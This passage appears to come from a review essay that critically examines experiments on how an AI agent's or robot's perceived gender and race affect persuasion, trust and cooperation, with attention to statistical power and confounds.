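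Busby's null result is much more informative. A simple comparison of final attitudes would give a 95% confidence interval of only about 0.06 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Adjusting for each person's attitude before the call, which was also measured, could narrow the interval further, because much of the variation in final attitudes was already present at the start.

The conflict may have explanations other than low power. A visitor with cash in hand, standing in front of a robot, is in a different situation from someone hearing an argument about defence spending by phone. Busby's null main effect could also hide a cross-gender pattern, and only a test of the interaction between the voice's gender and the listener's could rule that out.

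### The penalty for female voices that broke a stereotype

Busby's group described its results differently before the PNAS paper appeared. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary of the same experiment, also reports no overall effect of voice, but it adds that female voices faced "important penalties" for taking political positions at odds with gender stereotypes, while male voices did not. The university's Social Science and AI Lab listed the study as a work in progress in November 2025. Preece used the same words about penalties in a conference abstract, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*.

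The published paper keeps part of this finding in a weaker form. Век reports that female voices were slightly less persuasive in some situations when they defended positions traditionally associated with men, a penalty the earlier account called "important". This result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, and Век adds that it needs further testing. Both accounts report the same main result, that the voice's gender had no overall effect.

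In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for patterns that the experiment was not mainly designed to test. Here, two topics, two positions on each topic, two listener genders and three party groups make 24 possible subgroups of calls. If the voice made no difference in any of them, a researcher who tested all 24 at the 5% level would still expect about one significant gap by chance. There is no sign that Busby and colleagues searched in this way, but the example shows why a subgroup result deserves less confidence than the main comparison.

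The experiment also had less power to detect such a penalty. If half of the calls involved a position that clashed with the stereotype of women, about 1,075 people would have heard each type of voice defend such a position, and the smallest gap the researchers could reliably detect would rise to 0.12 standard deviations. Role congruity theory predicts that this gap is larger than the gap in the other half of the calls. The difference between the two gaps would have to be about 0.17 standard deviations to be reliably detected, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

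The penalty is also hard to interpret because the AI always argued against the participant's own view. Only people who had started out against higher defence spending heard the case for it, and only people who had started out in favour heard the case for lower spending. The researchers randomised the voice, so male and female voices can be compared fairly within each group. But if female voices did worse in only one group, the reason could be the position they took or the kind of people who heard it. People who oppose military spending may respond differently from its supporters to a woman's voice on any subject.

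The penalty is still a plausible hypothesis about a small effect, because role congruity theory predicts it and Videira and DeAndrea found a similar asymmetry in credibility ratings. Researchers could settle the question with a new experiment in which they choose one stereotype-breaking position in advance, assign it at random regardless of listeners' own views, and recruit enough people to detect a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation. At 80% power, that would take about 1,570 people per voice for that position alone.

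### Sales calls and tone of voice

People who join a survey panel may listen more patiently than people who get a call from a company. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five randomised field experiments in which chatbots made 123,946 calls to try to persuade customers. They varied the voice's wording, emotional tone, perceived age and perceived gender, and found no voice that worked best everywhere.

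Wording and tone had the clearest effects. Chatbots did better when they made plain statements than when they asked ordinary or rhetorical questions. Gentle and stern tones did better than a coquettish one. The perceived age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend.

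If the calls were spread evenly over the five experiments, each experiment would have had nearly 25,000. Comparing one half of those calls with the other could reliably detect a difference of about 0.036 standard deviations, such as a rise from 10% to roughly 11% in the share of customers who buy a product. The experiments would therefore very likely have detected a large general advantage for one gender.

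A one-point rise in the sales rate would give a company that makes a million calls 10,000 more sales, so businesses may have reason to care about effects that are too small to matter in a laboratory. They should be careful with the more detailed findings, though. Four features of the voice and four of the customer or setting give 16 possible pairings, and with so many calls, some differences can be statistically significant without being worth acting on. A company that wants to use a different voice at weekends should first check how much it would gain, and whether the gain recurs in a new set of calls.

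The combined effect of gender and tone also suggests another explanation for the museum donations. Siegel used one recording by a woman and one by a man. The male performer listened to the woman's recording and tried to match its timing and feel, but two performers rarely sound equally warm or enthusiastic. If the woman gave a more appealing performance, the female-voiced robot could have received more donations for reasons unrelated to gender. Any experiment with a single voice of each gender has this problem, and recruiting more listeners does not solve it.

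Busby's 14 voices are a considerable improvement, since one unusually charming voice could not determine the result. But if voices differ widely in how persuasive they are, 14 voices give a less precise estimate for male and female voices in general than one would expect from an experiment with thousands of listeners.

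## Gender, task and trust

An average effect of zero, like the one in the political phone calls, can hide opposite effects on different tasks. Role congruity theory predicts such opposite effects. Grassini and colleagues (2026) describe a common view among robotics researchers that people accept a robot more readily when its apparent gender fits the stereotype of its job. Studies of people's opinions about robots support this view better than studies of people working with robots.

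### Assistants and robots in gender-typed jobs

Videira and DeAndrea asked participants to evaluate AI assistants that appeared male or female and performed a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. They measured credibility as a combination of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. The task affected the credibility of very feminine assistants but not of masculine ones. Participants had no overall preference for female assistants.

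Researchers can choose how an assistant looks or sounds, but not how feminine each participant finds it. Someone who perceives an assistant as very feminine may also have stronger beliefs about what women are good at. Part of the pattern could therefore come from differences between participants.

Older studies of robots tested the same idea, often with pictures. In a 2012 experiment by Eyssel and Hegel, which Perugia and Lisy include in their review of 35 papers, 60 people saw two versions of a robot, one with short hair and one with long hair and more defined lips. They thought the short-haired version was better suited to stereotypically male tasks and the long-haired one to stereotypically female tasks. Seeing both versions may have prompted them to answer with a stereotype. Bernotat and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing robots with different waists and shoulders and showing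 each person only one drawing. People again found the female shape more suitable for female tasks, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the study.

The effect is less clear when people meet a robot at work. Tay and colleagues (2014) had 164 people interact with a robot called John or Joan. In a healthcare role, it took their temperature, and in a security role, it asked for their help with an intruder. People felt more warmly toward the female healthcare robot and the male security robot, but the robot's gender did not significantly affect how much they trusted or accepted it. Bryant and colleagues (2020) showed 150 people a video of the robot Pepper with a male, female or neutral name and voice. Its perceived gender did not affect how competent people thought it would be in various occupations, or how much they trusted that competence.

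In two learning experiments, a mismatch between a robot's gender and the subject it taught seemed to help. Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel (2017) had a robot instruct 120 people in memory, listening and visual tasks based on stereotypically male or female academic subjects. Participants were more willing to learn with the robot again when its gender did not match the subject. In a study by Pfeifer and Lugrin (2018), 45 women learned to build a web page, and those who learned most had a female robot that explained stereotypically male material. Both results are the opposite of what role congruity predicts, but the second study was very small, with about 11 women in each of its four conditions.

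### Hotel robots and the cost of a mistake

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of service robot occupational gender stereotypes on customers' willingness*, describe hotel receptionist as a stereotypically feminine role and hotel manager as a masculine one. In three studies, participants read scenarios about service robots and were more willing to use a robot when its gender matched the stereotype of its job, apparently because they expected a matching robot to do the job better and trusted it more.

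When the robot failed to provide the service properly, the advantage reversed, and participants were less willing to use the matching robot than the mismatched one. Hu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a good match raises expectations, so a failure causes more disappointment.

The reversal complicates the advice that hotels should match robots to stereotypes. A female robot receptionist may attract more guests at first but then lose more of them if it keeps getting bookings wrong, so the best choice would depend on how often the robot fails. Participants also only read scenarios, whereas guests at a real reception desk can judge a robot by whether it finds their booking.

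Another service experiment from 2022, *The effects of gender and personality of robot assistants on customers' acceptance*, varied a robot's gender (male or female) and personality (cooperative or competitive) separately. Customers tried to spell the five-letter surname of a Nobel laureate, such as Curie, from ten letter tokens while the robot gave advice. Perugia and Lisy report that robots with a stereotypical combination (cooperative female or competitive male) did no better overall than robots with the opposite combination. People were more willing to use the cooperative female robot than the competitive male one, but those robots differed in both gender and personality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gender.

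A 2022 study by Seo found that a female service robot produced more pleasure and satisfaction than a male one. Perugia and Lisy suggest that gender may matter more in service than elsewhere because people are used to seeing women in service jobs.

### How often gender made no difference

Perugia and Lisy's review covered 35 papers, with 3,902 participants and 132 measured outcomes. The robot's gender had a significant main effect on 22 of the outcomes, or 17%. If gender had no effect, about seven of the 132 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, so some of the 22 effects are probably real. There were also 32 significant interactions.

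| Type of outcome | Main effects of the robot's gender |
|---|---|
| Competence (10 outcomes) | None |
| Likeability (15) | None |
| Acceptance (8) | None |
| Credibility (3) | None |
| Stereotyped traits | Some: female robots seemed more caring, male robots more assertive |
| Suitability for a task | Some: mostly in line with stereotypes |
| Trust | A few: in conflicting directions |

Most of the significant main effects came from studies that used pictures. A person who sees only a picture of a robot has little else to base an answer on.

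The results on trust are inconsistent. Bernotat and colleagues expected people to feel more emotional trust in a female robot and to have more confidence in a male robot's abilities, but the female robot scored higher on both. In the first of two experiments by Law and colleagues (2020), 198 participants trusted a male robot more than a female one on average. The second experiment had 421 participants and varied how well the robot performed. In that experiment, the robot's gender had no effect on trust.

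Counting significant results can miss real effects when studies are small. The papers averaged about 111 participants. A study that divides 111 people into two groups can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, so it would usually miss a small effect. Many of the studies had more than two groups and even less power. The review is good evidence against large, general effects of a robot's gender on liking, acceptance or perceived competence, but it cannot exclude small ones.

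Of the 32 interactions, 16 involved the participant's own gender. Eight of these favoured a robot of the same gender as the participant, and eight favoured one of the opposite gender. Similarity attraction predicts that most would favour the same gender.

### Exploiting female partners and distrusting male ones

Questionnaires ask people how much they trust a machine, whereas in economic games a player who trusts the wrong partner loses money. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). Players earned points worth money.

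| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player goes team** | Player 70, partner 70 | Player 0, partner 100 |
| **Player goes solo** | Player 100, partner 0 | Player 30, partner 30 |

The zeros follow the payoffs in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which used a closely related game. A player earns more by going solo whatever the partner does: 100 points instead of 70 if the partner goes team, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner goes solo. But if both players go solo, they get 30 points each, instead of the 70 each they would get if both went team.

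The 402 participants, all from the United Kingdom, played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In eight rounds, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The partners were fictitious, and a computer chose their moves at random, so participants could not be responding to differences in how the partners played.

Players may go solo to take advantage of a cooperative partner, or because they fear ending up with nothing. To distinguish these motives, Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants to predict each partner's choice. They counted going solo as exploitation when the player expected the partner to go team, and attributed it mainly to distrust when the player expected the partner to go solo too.

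The measure of exploitation is convincing, because the player knowingly takes 100 points and leaves the partner with nothing. The measure of distrust is less convincing, because a selfish player who expects the partner to go solo would have gone solo anyway. Some players may also have decided to go solo first and then justified it by predicting that their partner would do the same.

The table shows how participants treated partners labelled male or female, as a share of all rounds with that kind of partner. It combines the published cooperation rates with figures on motives from the preprint, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024).

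| Partner's label | Cooperated | Exploited | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female human | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| Female AI | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| Male human | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Male AI | 40% | 15% | 45% |

Participants exploited female-labelled AI more than any other partner in the table, although they also cooperated with it more than with male-labelled AI. According to the paper's results section, distrust was most common towards male-labelled humans, at 54%, compared with 45% for male-labelled AI. The paper's summary states the opposite, that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans. Participants distrusted male-labelled AI much more than female-labelled AI.

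Participants exploited AI partners about 8 percentage points more often than human partners with the same gender label, whether that label was male or female. There is thus no sign here that a female label increased exploitation of AI more than it increased exploitation of humans. Female-labelled AI had the highest exploitation rate because participants exploited AI more than humans and female-labelled partners more than male-labelled ones.

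Participants exploited female-labelled partners more often than male-labelled ones because they more often expected them to cooperate. The published figures, which combine human and AI partners, imply that participants expected about 73% of female-labelled partners to go team, but only 40% of male-labelled ones. Among participants who expected cooperation, about 28% went solo whether the partner was labelled male or female, so the female label did not make them more willing to exploit a partner they considered cooperative.

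Bazazi and colleagues consider these expectations justified because the women in their study cooperated more than the men. But women cooperated in about 52% of rounds and men in about 45%, a gap of 7 points, while participants' predictions for women and men differed by 33 points. The yes-or-no question may have caused part of this exaggeration, because someone who thinks women are only slightly more likely than not to cooperate will predict cooperation from every woman.

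Both women and men cooperated more with AI partners labelled female, which does not support similarity attraction. Women cooperated with 61% of female-labelled AI partners and 44% of male-labelled ones, and men with 48% and 36%. For cooperation with AI, there was no significant interaction between the participant's gender and the partner's.

The instructions may have strengthened the effect of the labels. Participants read that the bots had learned by watching humans and playing among themselves, and had then chosen a gender based on that experience. Participants could reasonably take the label as a clue to how a bot would play, whereas the female voice of a commercial assistant gives no such clue. The label also stayed on the screen throughout, and each participant met all eight kinds of partner, which made gender hard to ignore.

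How much more people cooperate with humans than with AI may also depend on the country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 49% of American participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI, but in Japan the two rates were almost equal. In the British study, the overall difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

### Taking on a hard task with a female robot

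A machine's gender might also affect what people will attempt with its help. *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* describes two experiments with students in southern China. In the first, 169 students imagined working for an IT company that had to finish several months' work in one month. They could accept the job, with a bonus for success, or decline it without penalty. A picture showed the robot that would help them, either the female "Erica" or the male "Eric". On a nine-point scale, students' average willingness to accept the job was 6.3 with Erica and 5.4 with Eric.

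In the second experiment, 130 students prepared to solve 20 difficult visual puzzles while one of the same robots offered suggestions on the screen. The best performers would receive an extra reward. Average willingness was 6.8 with Erica and 6.1 with Eric. The differences equal about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, large enough to matter if they are reliable.

There is good reason to doubt that the robot's gender caused these differences. In each experiment, the students came from two classrooms, and everyone in a classroom saw the same robot. If one class was more diligent, had a more encouraging teacher or was in a better mood that day, the resulting difference would look like an effect of the robot's gender. To rule this out, the researchers would need to assign students to robots individually or use many classrooms.

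The study also concludes that trust explains the effect, because students in the second experiment trusted Erica more (an average rating of 6.8 against 6.0). But they rated their willingness before the puzzles and their trust afterwards, so their experience with the suggestions could have affected their trust. The main outcome of the second experiment was also a rating, although the study presents the experiment as a test of behaviour. The experiment does not show that students with Erica tried harder or solved more puzzles.

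Students rated the two robots almost equally capable (6.2 for Erica and 6.0 for Eric) and almost equally attractive. If the difference in trust is real, it probably did not come from a belief that Erica was better at puzzles.

### Where role congruity succeeds and fails

Role congruity accounts well for opinions about which robot suits which job. It also fits the hotel scenarios when the service goes well, and Videira and DeAndrea's results for feminine assistants. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that masculine assistants were equally credible on both kinds of task, because Koenig's general version should also predict a penalty for a male assistant on a feminine task. Eagly and Karau's original version, which was about women in leadership, fits the finding better.

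The theory is also hard to test when a role can be described in more than one way. Erica had the stereotypically feminine role of assistant, but the job was technical. According to *When Gender Meets Super Expertise* (2026), stereotypes in fields such as computing and engineering often favour male experts. Role congruity could therefore have explained a preference for either robot. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance whether they expect the role or the subject to matter, and by measuring which gender participants associate with each.

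The prisoner's dilemma involved no occupation or subject that the partner's gender could fit, yet the gender labels had a large effect on what participants expected. A general belief that women are more cooperative is enough to explain this.

Sociologists have long found that people working on a joint decision give less weight to a woman's opinion than to a man's, because they treat gender as a sign of ability. The most direct evidence against applying this theory to AI comes from two experiments in *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*. In the first, participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but a female AI influenced them as much as a male AI or a man did. The second experiment used two types of task, and the AI's gender made no difference in either.

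This null result is more informative because the study also included human partners, and so showed that its method could detect gender bias. The pattern is consistent with people discounting gender as evidence of a machine's ability. But the British participants clearly used gender to predict whether an AI would cooperate, so the pattern does not show that people ignore it altogether.

The two studies could be reconciled if people use an AI's gender more to judge its intentions than its competence. This would also fit the ratings of Erica and Eric, which differed on trust but not on capability, and Perugia and Lisy's review, which found no main effect on the ten competence outcomes. However, Perugia and colleagues (2021) found evidence against this explanation, since the gender of a robot's face affected how assertive and capable of acting it seemed, but not how warm. A good test would have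 the same AI give advice on a factual question and then negotiate over money. If the explanation is right, changing the AI's gender should affect how people negotiate with it more than whether they take its advice.

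## Perceived race, trust and cooperation

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that people who associate AI with Whiteness also tend to trust it more. Some experiments that vary an agent's apparent race suggest that people trust an agent that looks Black less than one that looks White, but others found the opposite or no difference. In several, the result depended on the user's own race.

### A Black sales bot that outscored the others

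In 2023, Nicole Davis and colleagues published an experiment in which people bargained with a chatbot for the best price on a holiday rental in New York. According to GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023), the three bots worked identically and differed only in the colours of a cartoon avatar, which suggested a Black, Asian or White person. Each participant bargained with one bot, chosen at random.

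Before the negotiation, participants answered questions about racial stereotypes. They tended to see Black people as less competent than White people and Asian people as the most competent, according to the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions*. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, however, people who negotiated with the Black bot gave it the highest ratings for competence, warmth and humanness, and they were the most satisfied.

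Davis attributes the reversal to expectation violation, in which people are more impressed by a good performance when they expected little. Vanessa Perry, a co-author, adds that people rarely see a Black man negotiating for a company, so the avatar itself was a surprise. The bot also represented the rental's owner, so participants who thought Black people were less likely to own property may have been impressed by its apparent status.

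*Gies research reveals AI chatbots influence racial stereotypes* (Gies College of Business, 2023) makes clear that this explanation is an inference. Some evidence suggests that Black agents are unusual. In *Do robots have race?*, Sparrow (2019) counted 125 human-like robots in a research database, only three of which had mainly black or brown surfaces, though chatbot avatars may be more varied.

Expectation violation could also explain why this result differs from that of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's experiment, in which people gave less demanding work to an AI supposedly trained on data from Black and Latino adults. Those participants had not seen the AI do anything, so they could rely only on their expectations, whereas Davis's participants rated a bot that had just negotiated with them. The same low expectations could therefore make people less likely to choose an AI but more likely to rate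 it well after using it.

Researchers could test this explanation. If it is right, participants with the most negative stereotype of Black people should have been the most impressed by the Black bot. The Asian bot should have come last, because participants expected the most from Asian people and all three bots performed equally well. If the bots negotiated badly, the Black bot should lose its advantage because the White and Asian bots would disappoint people more, much as the hotel robots that matched their job's stereotype lost more favour when they failed. Ordinary prejudice would instead lead people to judge a failing Black bot most harshly.

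Participants may also have been trying not to seem prejudiced. They had just answered questions about racial stereotypes, which would have made those who then met a Black avatar more aware of race. Or they may have judged the Black bot by a lower standard, so that "very competent" meant "very competent compared with what I expected". In that case, a high rating would not mean they would choose it over the others. An experiment that asked about stereotypes a week earlier, and then let people pick a bot for a second negotiation, would address both problems.

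The experiment also had no human negotiators. Davis and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on people, but a Black human who negotiated well might have impressed participants just as much.

### Skin tone and the sound of expertise

In *Effects of Rhetorical Strategies and Skin Tones on Agent Persuasiveness*, Mahmood and Huang (2022) also expected people to favour light-skinned agents but found no such preference. Their 59 participants imagined surviving a plane crash in the New Mexico desert and ranked nine items by importance for survival. An avatar with light or dark skin then argued for a different ranking, item by item. After each argument, participants could change their own list.

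The researchers also varied how expert the avatar sounded. The expert version gave detailed reasons, addressed the listener as "you" and spoke fluently. The novice version gave fewer details, talked about "people" in general, left pauses five times as long and used fillers such as "um" and "I suppose".

| Average result | Dark skin | Light skin | Expert speech | Novice speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
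| Places moved towards the agent's ranking | 3.79 | 2.53 | 4.23 | 1.79 |
| Similarity to the agent's ranking (1 = identical) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 3.33 | 3.86 | 2.72 |
| Rated intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.35 | 4.08 | 2.52 |

Expert speech improved every result (p < 0.001 for each). Skin tone made no significant difference to any rating. Participants moved items further towards the ranking of a dark-skinned agent (p = 0.036), but the effect on the similarity of the final rankings was just short of significant (p = 0.052).

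The evidence for an advantage of dark skin is weak. With 27 people in one group and 32 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference was about 0.4. The four avatars also differed in their faces and clothes, and each participant met one of the two that matched their gender, so a preference for one particular avatar could look like an effect of skin tone. Davis and colleagues reduced this problem by recolouring a single character.

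Mahmood and Huang suggest that participants may have overcompensated to avoid seeming racist, especially after the events of 2020 in the United States. One participant told them that the results would have been different in 2019. They also point out that participants found the avatars very machine-like, and that most participants were young people of colour. Of the 59, 34 were Asian, 11 White, 7 African American and 7 Hispanic or Latino.

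The experiment also roughly tests Davis's explanation, expectation violation. If people are impressed when a Black agent exceeds their expectations, dark skin should help an agent that sounds expert more than one that hesitates. Mahmood and Huang found no such interaction (p = 0.74). However, each of the four groups had only 12 to 19 people, so they could reliably detect an interaction only if the benefit of dark skin differed by about 1.5 standard deviations between expert and novice speech. The result therefore doesn't support expectation violation, but it is very weak evidence against it.

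### Users who favour their own group

Similarity attraction predicts that users will prefer agents of their own race. In *Race-Specific Advertising on Commercial Websites*, Appiah and Elias compared Black, White and ethnically ambiguous computer-generated characters on a commercial website. As predicted, Black users liked the character and the site more when the character was Black rather than White, and they remembered more about the product. But White users responded similarly whatever the character's race.

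Appiah and Elias had predicted this difference between Black and White users, which makes it more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. It may arise because people in a minority less often see their own group represented. This explanation fits Cave and Dihal's prediction about who notices a machine's race.

Similarity attraction does not explain why the ambiguous character persuaded both groups about as well as a character of their own race. Users may have found it similar enough to themselves, or they may have responded well to any character that did not clearly belong to another racial group.

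Other studies disagree about White users. Appiah and Elias cite earlier experiments by Baylor and Kim in which both Black and White students found a virtual tutor of their own race more engaging and likeable. But in Lau and colleagues' simulated job interviews, participants trusted an interviewer of their own race no more than one of another race, although they were slightly less likely to suspect ethnic bias.

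### Catching a pig with a racialised AI

In *Examining the Effects of Race on Human-AI Cooperation*, Atkins, Brown and Dancy studied whether people work with an AI, which is different from whether they like it. They used a version of the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can cooperate to catch a large animal or settle for something smaller alone. A player and an AI each moved a triangle around a small grid with a pig in the middle. The player earned 25 points if the two trapped the pig between them, or 5 points for leaving through an exit. Each move subtracted a point.

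The 186 participants were Americans, in roughly equal numbers Black and White. The researchers told a third of them that the AI had learned from a mostly Black population and a third that it had learned from a mostly White one. They said nothing about race to the rest. In fact, the AI had not learned from anyone and used the same path-finding algorithm in every game. These were the average final scores:

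| | "Trained on Black people" | "Trained on White people" | Race not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black players | 22.6 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| White players | 24.1 | 39.1 | 62.6 |

Atkins and colleagues suggest that White players were less willing to cooperate with the AI when they thought it had learned from Black people, while Black players were more willing. They add that Black players may have assumed the unlabelled AI was White, which would explain their low score with it.

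Chance could explain these differences, although they look large, because individual scores varied so much. Neither the description of the AI (p = 0.64) nor its interaction with the player's race (p = 0.17) had a significant effect. Only the overall difference between Black and White players was significant.

Players' written comments seem to support the researchers' account. When told that the AI had learned from Black people, 15 Black players but only 4 White players wrote that it was cooperating with them. With the other two descriptions of the AI, 11 and 10 White players wrote this. Each condition had about 31 White players, so the drop to 4 is suggestive, but the researchers compared several kinds of comment, and one might differ by chance.

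Swapnika Dulam and Dancy later ran the game with many more people, analysing data from 935 Americans who identified as Black, White, Asian, mixed or other. Some of the players who read that the AI had learned from Black or White people also saw a photograph of a Black or White person. This time, the interaction between the player's race and the description was significant (p < 0.01), but the description again had no significant main effect (p = 0.12).

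The larger study found a significant interaction, but the details differed from those of the first study. In the first study, White players rarely thought that the supposedly Black-trained AI was cooperating. In the larger one, they judged it to be cooperating slightly more often than the supposedly White-trained AI. Black players scored best with the Black-trained AI in the first study, but in the larger one Dulam and Dancy single out low scores among Black players in two of the three versions of that condition. One of those versions had no photograph and the other showed one of two Black faces. If scores were not also low with the other face, players may have been responding partly to the particular face they saw.

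Players who were Asian, mixed or other showed the clearest preference for the White-trained AI. They scored better with it and were more likely to write that it cooperated. Dulam and Dancy conclude that players of every background favoured the White-trained AI, but this fits poorly with White players' comments about cooperation.

Black players again scored low with the unlabelled AI. White players, who had done best with it in the first study, were now more likely to write that it worked against them. Both groups therefore responded less well to an AI with no stated race than to one labelled White, at least on some measures. This is hard to explain if people assume that an unlabelled AI is White. Stating any race might make an AI seem more human or give players more information to judge it by.

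In both studies, the score is also a poor measure of willingness to cooperate. In the larger study, players had at most 25 moves per round. A player who caught the pig in 10 moves gained 15 points, and one who left after 3 moves gained 2. One who trusted the AI but failed to trap the pig lost 25, so a trusting but unskilled player could score much worse than one who refused to cooperate.

Players in the larger study caught the pig in 60% to 70% of rounds and left early in only 9% to 12%, whatever they had read about the AI. The description therefore had little effect on whether they tried to cooperate. Most of the variation in scores came from how many moves players used and how often they ran out. This makes it hard to accept the earlier claim that a low score shows reluctance to work with the AI.

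Dulam and Dancy also built a simulated player to study how people made their choices. They used ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought as a set of rules that compete to decide the next action. Each rule has a utility, which changes after use:

new utility = old utility + α × (reward − old utility)

Here α is the learning rate. At the default rate of 0.2, a reward of 25 raises a rule's utility from 10 to 13, so the simulated player becomes more likely to use that rule again. The player could chase the pig, turn on the spot while waiting for the AI, or leave if the AI did not seem to be approaching the pig.

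The researchers compared the simulation's running scores with those of real players. For Asian, mixed and other players, the simulation accounted for 96% of the variation with either racial label, compared with 84% to 93% for White players and less than 50% for Black players. Dulam and Dancy suggest that Black players may have expected an AI to be less biased than people, since they tended to call the AI intelligent even when they scored badly.

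The simulation does not test that idea, because none of its rules refers to race. It models how someone might play the game, but not why a sentence about training data would change their play. The high figures are also less impressive than they seem, because running totals that rise steadily will resemble each other even if the players used different tactics. The poor fit for Black players shows that the simulation is missing something about how they played, which could be their view of the AI or how they moved around the grid.

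### Split-second decisions about dark and light robots

The evidence that people react worse to dark-coloured robots comes mainly from the shooter task. In the original version, which Correll and colleagues published in 2002, players briefly see pictures of Black and White men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet, and must quickly decide whether to shoot. Players tend to shoot armed men faster when the men are Black, and to decide not to shoot unarmed men faster when the men are White.

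In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) added pictures of the Nao robot in dark and light skin colours and found the same bias towards the robots. Scoop's *Robots and racism research* quotes Bartneck's conclusion that people show automatic biases towards darker robots just as they do towards people with darker skin.

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard objected that the experiment had primed participants to think about race. Participants had rated Black and White Americans before the task, and the task itself mixed robots with people. They might have carried their response to a Black man over to a robot of the same colour that appeared moments later.

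Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, answered the objection by removing the human pictures and asking about race only after the game. The bias in reaction times remained among 106 participants (p = 0.008). This is a good reply, but the new result was weaker than the original claim. Participants were slower to spare unarmed dark robots, by an average of about 6.5 milliseconds, or 1% of the reaction time, but they were no faster to shoot armed ones. Practice between the first and second halves of the game made about twice as much difference. The robot's colour also had no significant effect on how often participants made the wrong decision.

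Addison and colleagues then added a brown robot and two other robot models. Among 312 participants, the bias was no longer significant. The researchers' conclusion that the third colour had removed it is too strong, because the p-value was 0.073 and a small bias may well have remained. The new experiment also used fewer rounds, different pictures and younger participants. To show that the brown robot made the difference, the researchers would need to assign people at random to a game with two colours or three.

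Adding the brown robot seemed to change how people classified the dark one. The share of participants who called the dark robot Black or African American was 47% with two robot colours and 28% with three. If fewer people saw the robot as Black, a stereotype about Black people would have less effect on participants' reactions. Research with pictures of people found that the bias against Black men persisted when the task also included Latino and Asian men, so a robot's perceived race may depend more than a person's on which others are shown in the same task.

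The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Cue | Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | Colours of a cartoon avatar | Ratings after a negotiation | Participants who each met one of three bots | Black bot rated highest |
| Mahmood and Huang | Skin tone of an avatar | Changes to a ranking | 59 people in the US, over half of them Asian | Slightly more compliance with dark-skinned agents |
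| Appiah and Elias | Race of a website character | Attitudes and recall | Black and White web users | Black users favoured the Black character; White users had no preference |
| Atkins and colleagues | Statement about training data | Game score | 186 Black and White Americans | No significant effect of the statement |
| Dulam and Dancy | Similar statement, sometimes with a photograph | Game score | 935 Americans | Effect depended on the player's race |
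| Addison and colleagues, two colours | Colour of a robot | Reaction time | 106 Americans | Slightly slower to spare unarmed dark robots |
| Addison and colleagues, three colours | Colour of a robot | Reaction time | 312 Americans | No significant bias |

The two results that favour dark-skinned agents came from tasks in which people had time to think and had heard the agent make its case. The bias against dark robots appeared when people had less than a second to react and knew nothing about the robot except its colour. People may hold the same associations in both situations but correct for them, or overcorrect, when they have time. Since the experiments also differed in almost every other way, a better test would measure both quick reactions and considered ratings of the same agents.

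### Whether a robot's colour amounts to race

Many scholars now regard race as a social relation that depends on how people sort and treat one another. On this view, a robot has a race if people identify it as belonging to a racial group and therefore treat it differently, in ways that resemble how race affects the treatment of humans. Robots have no ancestors, but Sparrow, a philosopher and co-author of *Robots and racism*, argues that denying them a race for this reason relies on an outdated view of race as something in the body.

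Addison's two experiments again found that most people (86% and 75%) will name a skin-coloured robot's race when asked, even though "does not apply" was the first option. Sparrow argues that a fair amount of agreement is enough, because people also disagree about the race of some humans. Participants agreed that much about the light robot, which about two thirds called White, but they agreed much less about the dark robot once a brown one appeared beside it.

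Sparrow thinks the worry about priming is slightly misplaced here, since researchers also want to know people's conscious opinions, but still recommends asking people to describe robots in their own words. Atkins and colleagues came close to this by analysing free comments about very human-like robots. They report that robots made to look Black or Asian attracted almost twice as many dehumanising comments as those made to look White. Because these robots had human-like faces, the finding may not apply to a plastic robot in a different colour.

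In the Scientific American study of robot colours and jobs, participants could choose a silver robot, a teal one or one in any of four skin tones for each workplace, and about half chose silver or teal. When the researchers added a human worker to each scene, a new group was nearly six times as likely to choose a robot that matched the worker's skin tone. Many people evidently connected the robots' colours with human skin, though some may only have been matching colours in a picture. Participants usually gave practical reasons for their choices, such as that a dark robot would show less dirt on a building site.

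By contrast, Banks and Koban (2022) varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and gendered features and found that neither had much influence on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to apply a stereotype of robots instead. If people can name a robot's race without treating the robot differently because of it, that would satisfy Sparrow's first condition but not the second.

People may also care more about the race of the humans behind a machine than about the race the machine appears to be. *Justice behind the virtual mask* studied virtual influencers, computer-generated characters with social media accounts, that promoted the Black Lives Matter movement. The race of the character's creator had a substantial effect on credibility, but the character's own race did not, although the two interacted. A Black character with a White creator might seem insincere on this subject. It is less clear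 that users would think about who designed a hotel chatbot.

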